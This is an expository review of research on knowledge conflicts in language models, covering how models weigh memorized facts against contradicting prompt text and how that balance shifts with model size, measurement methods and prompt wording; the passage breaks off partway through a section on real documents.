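# When language models trust memorized knowledge over the prompt, and how model size changes this

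## What a model has learned and what its prompt says

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draw an answer from its training, which stored many facts in the numbers that make up the model, or from the prompt, the text that a user or program gives it. Usually the two agree, or the prompt contains nothing on the point. Sometimes they support different answers, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Since 2021, researchers have run many experiments to find out which source decides the output and whether the result changes as models get larger. This matters in practice because people give models new documents, house rules and unusual definitions that differ from the training data, and a model that returns the usual answer anyway is of little use to them.

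### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous amount of writing and adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns facts through these adjustments. "Warsaw" often follows "The capital of Poland is" in the training text, so training adjusts the weights to favour "Warsaw" there. The model learns proverbs and stock phrases the same way. If it has been trained on the proverb often enough, it will give "worm" nearly all the probability after "the early bird catches the".

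A model with only this training is called a base model. Most public chatbots are instruction-tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions or satisfy human raters.

Parametric knowledge, or memorized knowledge, is what a model learns in training and stores in its weights, which are also called parameters. Researchers have not settled exactly where it is stored. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) cites earlier work that located facts in the feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately. It also cites a later finding that attention heads, which carry information between positions, extract a fact when the text requires it. In a keynote lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025)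 is less sure about the role of the feedforward layers. Her group could remove most of the neurons it examined there without changing the predictions much, and she suspects that the attention weights matter for storage too.

Contextual information is everything the prompt supplies, including documents, instructions, definitions and worked examples. Yu and colleagues tested a very simple conflict between this information and what a model has memorized. In one prompt, they stated "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. The memorized answer is Warsaw, and the answer from the context is London. They made 62,992 prompts of this form from a list of 248 countries and their capitals, pairing each country with wrong cities, and counted how often each of the two names appeared in the model's answer.

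The experiments mainly used Pythia, a family of models whose training text anyone can search, so the researchers could check how often each country and city occurs in it. The more often a country appeared in training, the more often the model gave the memorized capital. The frequency of the wrong city in the prompt also mattered. A prominent city such as Beijing displaced the true capital less often than an obscure one such as Palikir. The influence of memorized knowledge therefore varies from fact to fact within a single model. This influence is called the prior, the probability a model assigns to an answer before taking the prompt's conflicting information into account.

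Replacing the true answer in a sentence or passage with a false one, as here, creates a substitution conflict. Other researchers write a coherent passage, meaning several fluent sentences that all support the false answer. The two methods give very different results.

### Three conflicts that look alike

The prompt doesn't make clear whether London is the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the task becomes ambiguous between reciting the known capital and overwriting it. The right answer depends on the intended reading, which is the interpretation that the prompt's author wants the model to act on. At least three situations can produce nearly the same prompt.

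In one, the sentence is simply false. A search tool has fetched a page with an error in it, or an attacker has planted text for the model to read, which security researchers call a prompt injection. A user who wants to know the capital of Poland is then best served by Warsaw, and a model that resists the sentence is working correctly. It would be odd to count this as a failure to read. (If the user asks what the page claims, the correct answer is London again.)

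In another case, the prompt conflicts with the model's memory because the facts have changed. If Poland had moved its government after the model's training ended, the sentence would be true, and the model would be right to follow it. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a common cause of conflict between prompt and memory, and keeping models current is one of the main reasons for giving them documents. But a false statement and an updated one can be identical word for word, so only the source, the date or the surrounding detail can distinguish them.

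Augenstein's group sorted facts into static ones, temporal ones that change over time, and disputable ones that depend on viewpoint, then gave models contexts that contradicted their stored answers. The models updated their answers less readily for facts that change regularly than for facts that never change. This is some evidence that models do the reverse of what they should, since a careful reader would reject a manipulated statement about a fixed fact.

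The remaining case is an instruction or a redefinition, such as "For this exercise, treat London as the capital of Poland." This makes no claim about the world, so a model that knows the capital is Warsaw should still follow the prompt, unless it ought to refuse the instruction on other grounds. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between a claim and an instruction exact for a coin of unknown bias. If a source reports that heads has a probability of 0.55, an ideal reasoner discounts the report according to the source's reliability and drops it once enough tosses contradict it. If the prompt instead orders the reasoner to treat the probability as exactly 0.55 regardless of any observations, the order is a constraint with infinite weight, and no number of tosses should change the answer.

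In a strong-prior task, the answer that the instructions call for competes with a highly probable memorized answer. A public contest to find tasks with inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow, collected several strong-prior tasks. Some of these tasks later showed U-shaped scaling, where performance falls and then rises as model size increases.

Published classifications divide these conflicts differently. *ConflictBank* (2024) separates misinformation, change over time, and words with several meanings, while *DYNAMICQA* (2024) cites a survey that traces conflicts to outdated training or to misinformation. Neither scheme includes explicit instructions, which are the clearest case for someone trying to steer a model. *ConflictBank*'s category of ambiguous words is close to redefinition, except that a redefinition specifies the meaning instead of leaving the reader to choose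 one.

Changing the user's request can also reverse the right answer, even when the conflicting passage stays the same. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) held the underlying facts constant and varied the task. Some tasks required the model to answer from the passage alone, some to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage, and some to report both views. On the passage-only task, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its stored answer than when the two agreed. On the own-knowledge task, a plausible contradiction cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. A single tendency to trust memory too much or too little cannot explain both results.

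Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from comparing experiments on different situations. His clearest contrast gives a model the same false sentence with two different instructions. The model should follow the sentence when told to answer only from the document, and contradict it when told to use its own knowledge. The argument is persuasive for these two requests, and it applies at least as strongly to the differences between false, updated and stipulated facts. A finding that a model "ignores the context" means little unless we know which kind of fact the context contained.

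### Counting the outcomes

The usual measure comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They first kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from an unaltered passage. Then they replaced the answer in the passage with another name and sorted the model's new outputs into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. The memorization ratio is

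memorization ratio = memorized answers ÷ (memorized answers + answers from the context)

If a model answers 100 conflict prompts with 40 memorized answers, 50 answers from the context and 10 others, its memorization ratio is 40/90, or 44%. Its context-following rate, the share of all conflict prompts answered from the context, is 50/100, or 50%. The two figures do not add up to 100% because only the context-following rate includes the 10 other answers in its denominator.

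Because the ratio leaves out answers in the "other" group, a model with 4 memorized answers, 5 from the context and 91 others would score the same 44%, even though the conflict has mostly broken its ability to answer. Longpre and colleagues found that substitution pushed a large portion of outputs into this group. Comparing models of different sizes on the ratio alone is therefore risky if the larger ones also produce fewer of these answers.

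Interpreting the ratio also requires a judgement about what the model ought to do. Longpre and colleagues were testing systems that read a retrieved document and report what it contains, so they always treated the substitute as the preferred answer. For a system that should catch errors in its sources, a high ratio on the same prompts would be desirable.

### Prior odds and evidence

A small piece of arithmetic helps to keep memory and reading apart. Let the prior odds of the memorized answer be its probability relative to the context's answer before the conflicting sentence arrives. Odds of 9 mean that the model rates Warsaw nine times as probable as London. Let the strength of the contextual evidence be the factor by which the sentence in the prompt shifts those odds toward London. Then

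odds of the context's answer = strength of the contextual evidence ÷ prior odds of the memorized answer

The table works this through for three models. All the numbers are invented, for illustration only.

| Invented model | Prior odds of Warsaw | Evidence for London | Odds of London | Context-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30 | 3.33 | 77% |
| B | 999 | 300 | 0.30 | 23% |
| C | 999 | 9,990 | 10 | 91% |

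To turn odds into a percentage, divide the odds by the odds plus one: 3.33/4.33 is 77%.

Model A is small, and B and C are two possible larger models. Both have a much stronger memory of Warsaw than A, with prior odds 111 times as high. B draws ten times as much evidence from the sentence as A does, but it gives the context's answer less than a third as often, because its prior odds grew by more than its evidence did. C draws 333 times as much evidence as A, which outweighs its stronger memory, so it gives the context's answer more often than A. Scale, meaning either a model's parameter count or the computation spent on training it, can thus increase or decrease context-following, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect one over the other. A fall in context-following also doesn't prove that larger models are worse at reading the prompt, since B follows the context less often than A despite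 drawing more evidence from it.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the log odds of the context's answer are the log of the evidence minus the log of the prior odds. Both terms grow, and the output depends on the difference between them. When they are nearly equal, a modest change in either one changes the output a lot, but when they are far apart, the same change has little effect. If a program always takes the most probable answer instead of sampling, the percentages in the table no longer apply, and A and C answer London every time while B never does. Published experiments that choose answers this way get intermediate rates because they average over many facts, some with weak priors and some with strong ones.

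Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to measure the two sides separately. They objected that the memorization ratio gives one number for a whole model, with no way to tell a stubborn fact from a weak context. Their persuasion score compares the model's probabilities over possible answers with and without a given context:

persuasion = sum over answers of p(answer with context) × log [p(answer with context) ÷ p(answer without context)]

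A score of zero means that the context changed nothing. Averaging the score over many contexts for one question gives the susceptibility of the question's subject, here Poland, which is how easily contexts in general can shift answers about it. The invented models show why this differs from counting outputs. With natural logarithms, the sentence about London scores 1.26 in A and 1.06 in B. It moves B's probabilities nearly as far as A's, but B started so much closer to certainty that Warsaw is still its most probable answer.

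Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. As size grew, contexts that mentioned the subject of the question became more persuasive relative to contexts that did not. Larger models were also less easily swayed about real entities than about made-up ones, and this gap generally widened with size, while the smallest showed no significant difference. These results are consistent with memory and reading improving together. They do not show which improves faster, because each result compares two sets of prompts within a model, and Du and colleagues approximated a model's answer by its next token only. The models are also small by present standards and had no instruction training.

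### Where the picture comes from, and how far to trust it

Dividing an answer into prior and evidence is an application of Bayes' rule. Its use here comes from a theory of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits the first such account to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish".

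Why should training on ordinary text produce this? Documents hang together. A biography keeps moving from names to nationalities to occupations, so predicting its next word well requires working out what sort of document it is. Xie and colleagues call that hidden property a concept. At the prompt, the model weighs the concepts that could have produced the text so far, and its prediction is the average over them:

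p(output given prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output given concept and prompt) × p(concept given prompt)

(With a continuous range of concepts, the sum becomes an integral.) The second factor depends on the prior, which is how common the concept was in training, and on the evidence, which is how well the concept explains the prompt. Each further example multiplies the evidence against the wrong concepts, until the right one has nearly all the weight.

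Xie and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly strict conditions. The model must match its training distribution exactly, and that distribution must be a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple kind of random text generator. The concept behind the prompt must be among those in training. Each example must also carry more information about the concept than is lost through the prompt's unnatural format, where one biography breaks off and another begins. No real model meets all these conditions. In their small synthetic experiments, larger models learned better from the prompt even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones.

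How well does the arithmetic describe real models? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted it to three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B. They filled prompts with up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the manner of some unusual persona, such as a narcissist, and tracked how often the model continued in character. They also tried flipped labels, examples with systematically exchanged labels, on sentences from financial news. Their formula for the log odds of the new behaviour after N examples is

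log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting log odds, negative when the model leans against the behaviour, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before. For a while little happens, then the behaviour switches over quickly, at the point where accumulated evidence cancels the prior. If α were 0.5, a prior twice as strong in log terms would take four times as many examples to overcome. They also added a vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward or away from the persona, and the effect behaved like a shift in b. The fitted formula predicted held-out measurements closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on average across the five persona tasks. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits an equation of the same form to tasks in which a model learns the structure of a graph from its prompt, and proposes that more complex hypotheses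 start with a worse prior.

That is decent support, but for a narrower claim than it may seem. Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the same behaviour they were modelling, without measuring the prior separately. They fitted averages instead of single responses and considered only two competing concepts at a time. They also left larger models to future work, and a good fit at 8 billion parameters doesn't indicate how b and γ change at 400 billion.

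Other tests have gone against the Bayesian reading. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a consistency requirement that any Bayesian learner must meet. A model might see fifty outcomes of a trial and predict the next, or it might first make up several further outcomes and predict the one after those. The made-up outcomes contain no new information, so a Bayesian learner's prediction, averaged over many such runs, must stay the same. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met this requirement over short stretches, but in some settings their predictions drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

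Li and colleagues measured how firmly models of different sizes hold a belief formed from coin tosses in the prompt. A reasoner with no initial view who has seen k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both yield 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. A belief's weight is the number of new tosses it is worth, and after 64 tosses it should be 64. In nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the tosses one by one, and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the weight was between 58 and 67 for either form of prompt.

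A coin has no memorized answer comparable to Warsaw, so these results mostly concern how models use evidence in the prompt. They make it hard to treat the strength of that evidence as a fixed property of a model, because it depends on how the prompt presents the evidence, and adding parameters did not remove this dependence. The log-odds account is best read as naming two quantities that any explanation has to cover. Real models need not combine them as Bayes' rule would.

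The question about scale is whether, as models grow, their prior on memorized answers strengthens faster than their ability to use the prompt. The context-following rate alone is not enough to tell, because it reflects only the gap between the two. To learn which one changed, an experimenter has to hold one of them roughly constant, for instance by comparing famous facts with obscure ones under the same false sentence, or by strengthening the prompt while keeping the fact the same.

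## Substituted facts tested across model sizes

Longpre and colleagues measured the memorization ratio at four model sizes in 2021 and found that it rose steeply with parameter count, from under 15% to at least 50%. Experiments on newer models mostly show a rise too, but they differ on its size and on which models show it. Part of the rise occurs because small models have stored fewer facts to fall back on, rather than because the preference for memory grows with size.

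### Swapped names in retrieved passages

The questions came from two public collections, Natural Questions and NewsQA, which pair each question with a passage that contains the answer. A program found the questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organization or place, then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the same collection. For example, "The United States declared war on Germany" became "The United States declared war on Taiwan", while the question still asked whom the US fought in World War I. Human graders judged 84% of a sample of altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals, so even a careful human reader would fall well short of a perfect score on this test.

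Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned, or trained further, four versions of Google's T5 language model, with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They used questions from Natural Questions, each paired with one passage fetched by a search program. Training adjusted the model's weights to make the correct answer more probable. When the passage didn't contain the answer, training could do this only by storing the answer in the weights, and a larger model has more room to store it.

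Some of the memory in this experiment came from fine-tuning. The memorization ratio rose steeply with model size on the fine-tuning questions and on new questions that shared an answer with one of them. On new questions with answers that weren't in the fine-tuning set, the ratio was much lower, although it also rose in the largest models. The finished model relied more on memory when the search program supplied less relevant passages during fine-tuning, and the ratio fell almost to zero when every training passage contained the answer.

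To reduce this reliance on memory, Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the fine-tuning data, with the substitute as the correct answer, which enlarged the data by about a quarter. The memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the fine-tuning questions and from 27.1% to 1.9% on new questions with familiar answers. With unfamiliar answers, it had been only 1.5% before the change. On unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for questions with unfamiliar answers, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the fine-tuning questions. A model trained this way will presumably also repeat a planted falsehood. Before the change, the T5 model had some protection against absurd falsehoods. It kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar material when a program replaced a number or date with a name.

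In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) objected that practical systems give a model many passages at once. They built readers on the 770-million-parameter T5, supplied up to 100 passages per question, and substituted the answer in all of them. The memorization ratio fell from 14.1% with one passage to 3.6% with 100 on Natural Questions, and from 34.8% to 8.5% on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.

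The training passages explain the drop on Natural Questions. One retrieved passage contained the answer 48.5% of the time, and a set of 100 contained it 88.7% of the time, so the reader trained on 100 passages could nearly always learn to copy. The number of passages at test time doesn't explain the drop, because that reader had a ratio of 1.5% even when it received only one. The remaining reliance on memory came almost entirely from fine-tuning. The ratio was 4.1% for answers that had occurred in the fine-tuning data and 0.5% for answers that had not.

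Memory seemed to matter more when the passages contradicted one another. Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, and the reader model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. They concluded that the model used parametric knowledge to break ties. That is plausible, but some substitutes were so odd, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" for the team that the Lions played on Thanksgiving, that the model might have favored the original answer even without having memorized it. Chen and colleagues did not compare model sizes, and they warned that their low ratios would not hold for models that had memorized much more than T5.

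### World capitals

Base models avoid the complication of fine-tuning, because whatever they recall comes from general training text. Yu and colleagues ran their prompts about capitals on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-2 series. Larger models gave the true capital more often and the false one less often. This change appeared first for the countries that the training text mentions most, and extended to rarer ones as model size increased.

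Longpre and colleagues found that T5 models gave up the original answer more easily for a famous substitute than for an obscure one, at least on familiar questions, whereas Yu and colleagues found the reverse for cities. Nobody has tested why the results differ. A possible reason is that Longpre's famous substitutes were people, who can appear in many kinds of sentences, while training ties a famous capital firmly to its own country.

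In *Memory vs. Context?*, the fullest test of model size so far, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models: seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2, eleven from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and nine from Mistral's Ministral-3 family. The models ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tests used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, and smaller sets about athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders and headquarters, and official languages. Every model received the same plain text without chat formatting and had ten tokens to answer, so the models built for long reasoning had no room to reason.

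Their main measure is the share of all prompts on which the model gave the memorized answer. Unlike the memorization ratio, it includes "other" answers in the denominator. They compared this share with parameter count using rank correlation, which is +1 when the share always rises with size, 0 when there is no relation, and −1 when the share always falls.

| Relation | Prompts | Memorized answers, average of 31 models | Correlation with size |
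|---|---|---|---|
| Company founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 |
| Book author | 500 | 18% | +0.81 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 |
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 |
| All relations pooled | | 24% | +0.53 |

Every correlation is positive and statistically significant, so larger models gave more memorized answers. But the 31 models are far from independent of each other. The nine Ministral-3 models, for example, come in only three sizes. Size is also mixed up with the amount of training data. Pythia, which supplies several of the smallest models, was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Qwen3 was reportedly trained on 36 trillion. Rank correlations also use only the order of the values, so they don't show how much the share of memorized answers rises with size.

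Comparing models within a family removes most of the difference in training data, and the correlation varies by family. Averaged over the six relations, it is +0.85 for the Qwen3 base models, +0.72 for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and +0.50 for Pythia, although Pythia's is −0.56 for company headquarters. GPT-2 averages +0.20 over only three relations, because none of its models gave a memorized answer on the other three. Ministral-3 averages between +0.50 and +0.58 depending on the stage of training, but it has only three sizes, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers a correlation of +1 to +0.5.

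On one set of prompts covering all six relations, the smallest Qwen3 base model followed the context 89% of the time and the largest 40%. Pythia's rate, by contrast, was 71% at 160 million parameters and 81% at 12 billion, with no steady trend in between.

### Facts that a small model never learned

A model cannot revert to a fact it never learned, so its raw rate of memorized answers depends partly on how many facts it knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model knows 20 of 100 facts and reverts to memory on half of those when the prompt contradicts them. Its raw rate is 10%. A large model that knows 80 of the facts and reverts on a quarter of them has a raw rate of 20%. The raw rates alone would suggest that the large model relies more on memory, although it is half as likely to revert on a fact it knows.

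Fouilhé and colleagues checked for this by asking for the same facts without any false sentence. Recall rose with size in every family. Pythia produced 13% of the facts at 160 million parameters and 53% at 12 billion, and the Qwen3 base models went from 28% to 64%. No GPT-2 model, and no Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, named any book author correctly. When one of these models repeats a false author from its prompt, it has no competing answer to give, so the result isn't evidence of how it handles conflict. The correlation of +0.81 for book authors therefore partly reflects how many authors each model had learned.

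The same problem affects the 2021 result. Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, but a model can copy the answer from the passage without having memorized it. A small T5 model could therefore pass this filter and have no memorized answer to revert to when the passage is altered.

The confound largely doesn't affect capitals and official languages, because every model of at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of both when nothing in the prompt contradicted them. These two relations also have the weakest correlations, +0.48 and +0.43, compared with roughly +0.8 for the rest, as we would expect if missing knowledge inflated the other figures.

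Something does remain on the capitals after allowing for it. Fouilhé and colleagues divided the countries into ten equal groups by frequency, and averaging over the groups gives the share of memorized capitals for each base model:

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Memorized capitals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 | 5%, 7%, 13%, 31% |
| Pythia | 0.2, 0.4, 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3%, 10%, 15%, 39%, 64%, 34%, 44% |
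| Qwen3 base | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 14%, 13%, 21%, 23%, 28% |
| Ministral-3 base | 3, 8, 14 | 30%, 43%, 67% |

Among models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, if recall rose from 85% to 100% and the models reverted on the same fraction of the facts they knew, the share of answers that give the memorized capital would grow by a factor of at most 1.18. Qwen3 would go from 13% to about 16%, and Ministral-3 from 30% to about 36%. The actual figures are 28% and 67%, so the larger models in these two families revert more often on capitals that the smaller ones also know.

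Pythia shows no such trend above 1.4 billion parameters. Its share peaks at 2.8 billion, falls by almost half at 6.9 billion and recovers a little at 12 billion. Yu and colleagues had stopped at 2.8 billion, so extending their trend would have given wrong predictions for the next two models. The share is just as irregular in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, rising to 29% at 8 billion parameters, dropping to 1% at 14 billion and reaching 12% at 32 billion.

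A cleaner design would first ask each model every question without the false sentence, then score only the facts it got right. Fouilhé and colleagues measured recall for each relation but calculated their correlations over all prompts, so the exact size of the correction for the other four relations is still unknown.

### Famous and obscure facts

Comparing famous facts with obscure ones under the same false sentence should vary how strongly the model has memorized the answer while keeping the prompt nearly constant. Pythia models show the pattern Yu and colleagues reported. The 12-billion-parameter model gave the memorized capital for 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and for 75% of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of this kind in 17 of the 31 models. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters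 gave nearly the same result for famous and obscure countries.

They suggest two explanations. Training on 36 trillion tokens may fix even rare countries in memory, so that fame no longer makes a difference. Or their estimate of fame may be off, since it came from general word-frequency lists rather than Qwen's training text. The smaller Qwen3 models are evidence against the second explanation. The 4-billion-parameter base model reportedly trained on the same amount of text, and by the same frequency estimate it went from 2% to 66%. The effect seems to disappear only in larger models with very long training runs.

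A third possibility is that the 14-billion-parameter model gave too few memorized answers, under 3% in every group, for a difference between groups to be visible. Its base version, though, is about as flat across groups, at 21% to 32%. If the cause is instead that the model remembers even rare facts firmly, capitals are now too easy for this kind of experiment, and testing larger models requires facts more obscure than the capital of Palau.

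Du and colleagues compared famous with unknown subjects in a different way, by inventing the unknown ones. For each of 122 kinds of fact they took 50 real subjects, such as the singer Adele, and had GPT-4 make up 50 more. They then calculated the susceptibility of each. Formally, this score compares the model's answers in each context with its answers averaged over all the contexts, so that

susceptibility = entropy of the answers overall − average entropy of the answers once the context is known

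Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Suppose that half the contexts name London as the capital of Poland and half name Paris, and that a model answers Warsaw 80% of the time and the city in the context 20% of the time. Overall its answers are 80% Warsaw, 10% London and 10% Paris, with an entropy of 0.64. Given one particular context the entropy is 0.50, so the susceptibility of Poland is 0.14. For an invented country, a model that always repeats the city in the context would have a susceptibility of 0.69. (The numbers are again invented, with natural logarithms.)

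In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than made-up ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. This gap widens with model size, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that larger models have stronger prior knowledge. Comparing the two groups within the same model helps, because a general habit of copying would affect both. But a small model has never learned many of the real subjects and treats them much like invented ones, so the gap would widen with size even if larger models held each known fact no more firmly than small ones do.

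On yes-or-no questions, a context that began with "Definitely" was more persuasive than a plain one, and the difference was largest in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suspect that smaller models are worse at using the context at all and that larger ones have priors too strong for tone to shift, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

### Copying and reading

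A model can reach a high context-following rate by reading the prompt correctly or by simply repeating the last city it saw. To distinguish the two, Fouilhé and colleagues used some prompts stating that the capital of Poland is London and others stating that it is not London. They counted how often the model gave the city in the prompt a higher probability than the true capital. In the negated version, this preference is wrong according to both the prompt and memorized knowledge.

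| Pythia model | Prefers the prompt's city after "is London" | After "is not London" |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96% | 97% |
| 410 million | 89% | 81% |
| 1 billion | 84% | 68% |
| 1.4 billion | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9 billion | 54% | 23% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model preferred London almost every time, whether the prompt affirmed or denied it. Its 96% in the first column is therefore evidence that it copies, not that it can be steered. The difference between the columns grows from nothing to 42 points at 12 billion parameters, so the larger models' preferences depend much more on what the sentence means. The 12-billion-parameter model follows the prompt's meaning better than the smallest one, although the first column alone makes it look far less responsive to the prompt.

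Repetition has a strong effect as well. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice before the question, every Pythia model preferred it in 85% to 97% of prompts. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had done so in only 29% after a single statement. The large gap between sizes thus nearly closes when the prompt contains one more copy of the same sentence, which suggests that the priors of the larger Pythia models were only slightly too strong for a single statement to overcome. (A repeated claim is no better supported than a single one, so the result is less welcome if the claim is a planted falsehood.)

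### Wording and filler

In the tests described so far, whenever Fouilhé and colleagues put a false sentence in the prompt, they asked for the fact in the same way. In a further test, they kept the false sentence and varied the text after it across five forms, including a question and answer, the bare opening "The capital of Poland is", and that opening preceded by "I learned that" or "Of course". The instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters gave the memorized capital in 0% of prompts with the question, 71% with the bare opening and 95% with "Of course". The 32-billion-parameter model gave it in 2% of prompts with the question and 95% with "Of course".

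The paper's abstract puts the largest effect of wording at 80 percentage points, while the body puts it at 95. The 95-point figure is the Qwen3 result just described, the largest effect in the test of all 31 models. The 80-point figure seems to come from a separate test on Pythia alone, where the wording moved the result by at least that much, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Larger models tended to be more sensitive to wording. The spread between the five forms of question was 7 to 16 points in GPT-2, and in Pythia it grew from 23 points at 160 million parameters to 90 at 12 billion. One plausible reason is that "Of course" usually introduces common knowledge, and larger models have learned more about what text follows such phrases. Changing a few words can switch the two big Qwen3 models between following the prompt and relying on memorized knowledge, so neither behavior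 describes them in general. An experiment that compares sizes on a single form of question may be comparing how the models respond to that form.

Irrelevant text also changes how often models follow the context. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology between the false sentence and the question, and context-following in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 29% to 93%. When the biology came before the false sentence instead, the rate was only 41%, even though the false capital then came right before the question. In some other models, the same filler lowered context-following, by 28 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen3 model and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Filler consisting of true statements about other countries' capitals reduced context-following at almost every size of Pythia.

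Adding the biology text also changes which sizes of Pythia model follow the context most often. The 12-billion-parameter model becomes the least likely to follow it, at 62%, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which was the least likely without the text, becomes one of the most likely. Relevant text was the only addition that shifted every model in the same direction. A fluent passage supporting the false answer raised context-following in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points and by as much as 57.

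## How the form of the evidence and the task change the outcome

Some experiments find that models keep their memorized answers, and others find that they repeat whatever the prompt states. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the prompts. The false evidence may be a swapped name or a coherent passage, and it may appear alone or beside evidence for the memorized answer. The instructions may also specify which source to use. Any of these differences can change whether the same model keeps its memorized answer, so they matter a great deal when comparing models of different sizes.

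### Passages written to support the false answer

Jian Xie, Kai Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that swapping names produces incoherent passages, so they had a language model write the false evidence instead. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reproduce one of these passages, which states that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. The passage cites an official government website and adds that Néma has the royal palace and the seat of government.

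In the comparison passage, made by Longpre's method, the British fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven. The passage still mentions the clouds, the golden gates and the keys to the kingdom, which all point to Saint Peter. A model that answers "Saint Peter" has support from its memory and from most of the passage, whereas the Néma passage contains no such clues to the true answer.

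When models saw only a coherent false passage, they usually adopted its answer. When they also saw a passage supporting their memorized answer, they tended to keep that answer. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a strong confirmation bias. Prompts with evidence on both sides are common in practice. Liu and colleagues searched Google for unambiguous factual questions and had people read the top ten results. For about 25% of the questions, the results supported more than one answer.

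The two results are compatible. Suppose a model's prior odds are 9 to 1 for Warsaw over London, and a good passage for either city multiplies that city's odds by 100. A passage for London alone gives London odds of 100 to 9, or a probability of 92%. If the prompt also contains an equally good passage for Warsaw, the two cancel out and London's probability falls to 10%. This model gives both passages equal weight, yet its memorized answer, Warsaw, still has a 90% probability. Real models may also weigh the passages unequally, but counting their answers is not enough to establish that.

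### Real documents and mistaken memories

Most of these experiments use false text to contradict something the model has memorized correctly. Kortukov and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which a true document should correct a mistaken memory. They used six public question sets in which each question comes with a real passage containing the answer. They first asked each model the questions without the passage and kept only those it got wrong. They also removed wrong answers that didn't contradict the passage, such as answers that were too broad. Then they asked the remaining questions again with the passage in the prompt. For example, one model had answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the answer in the passage was cholera.

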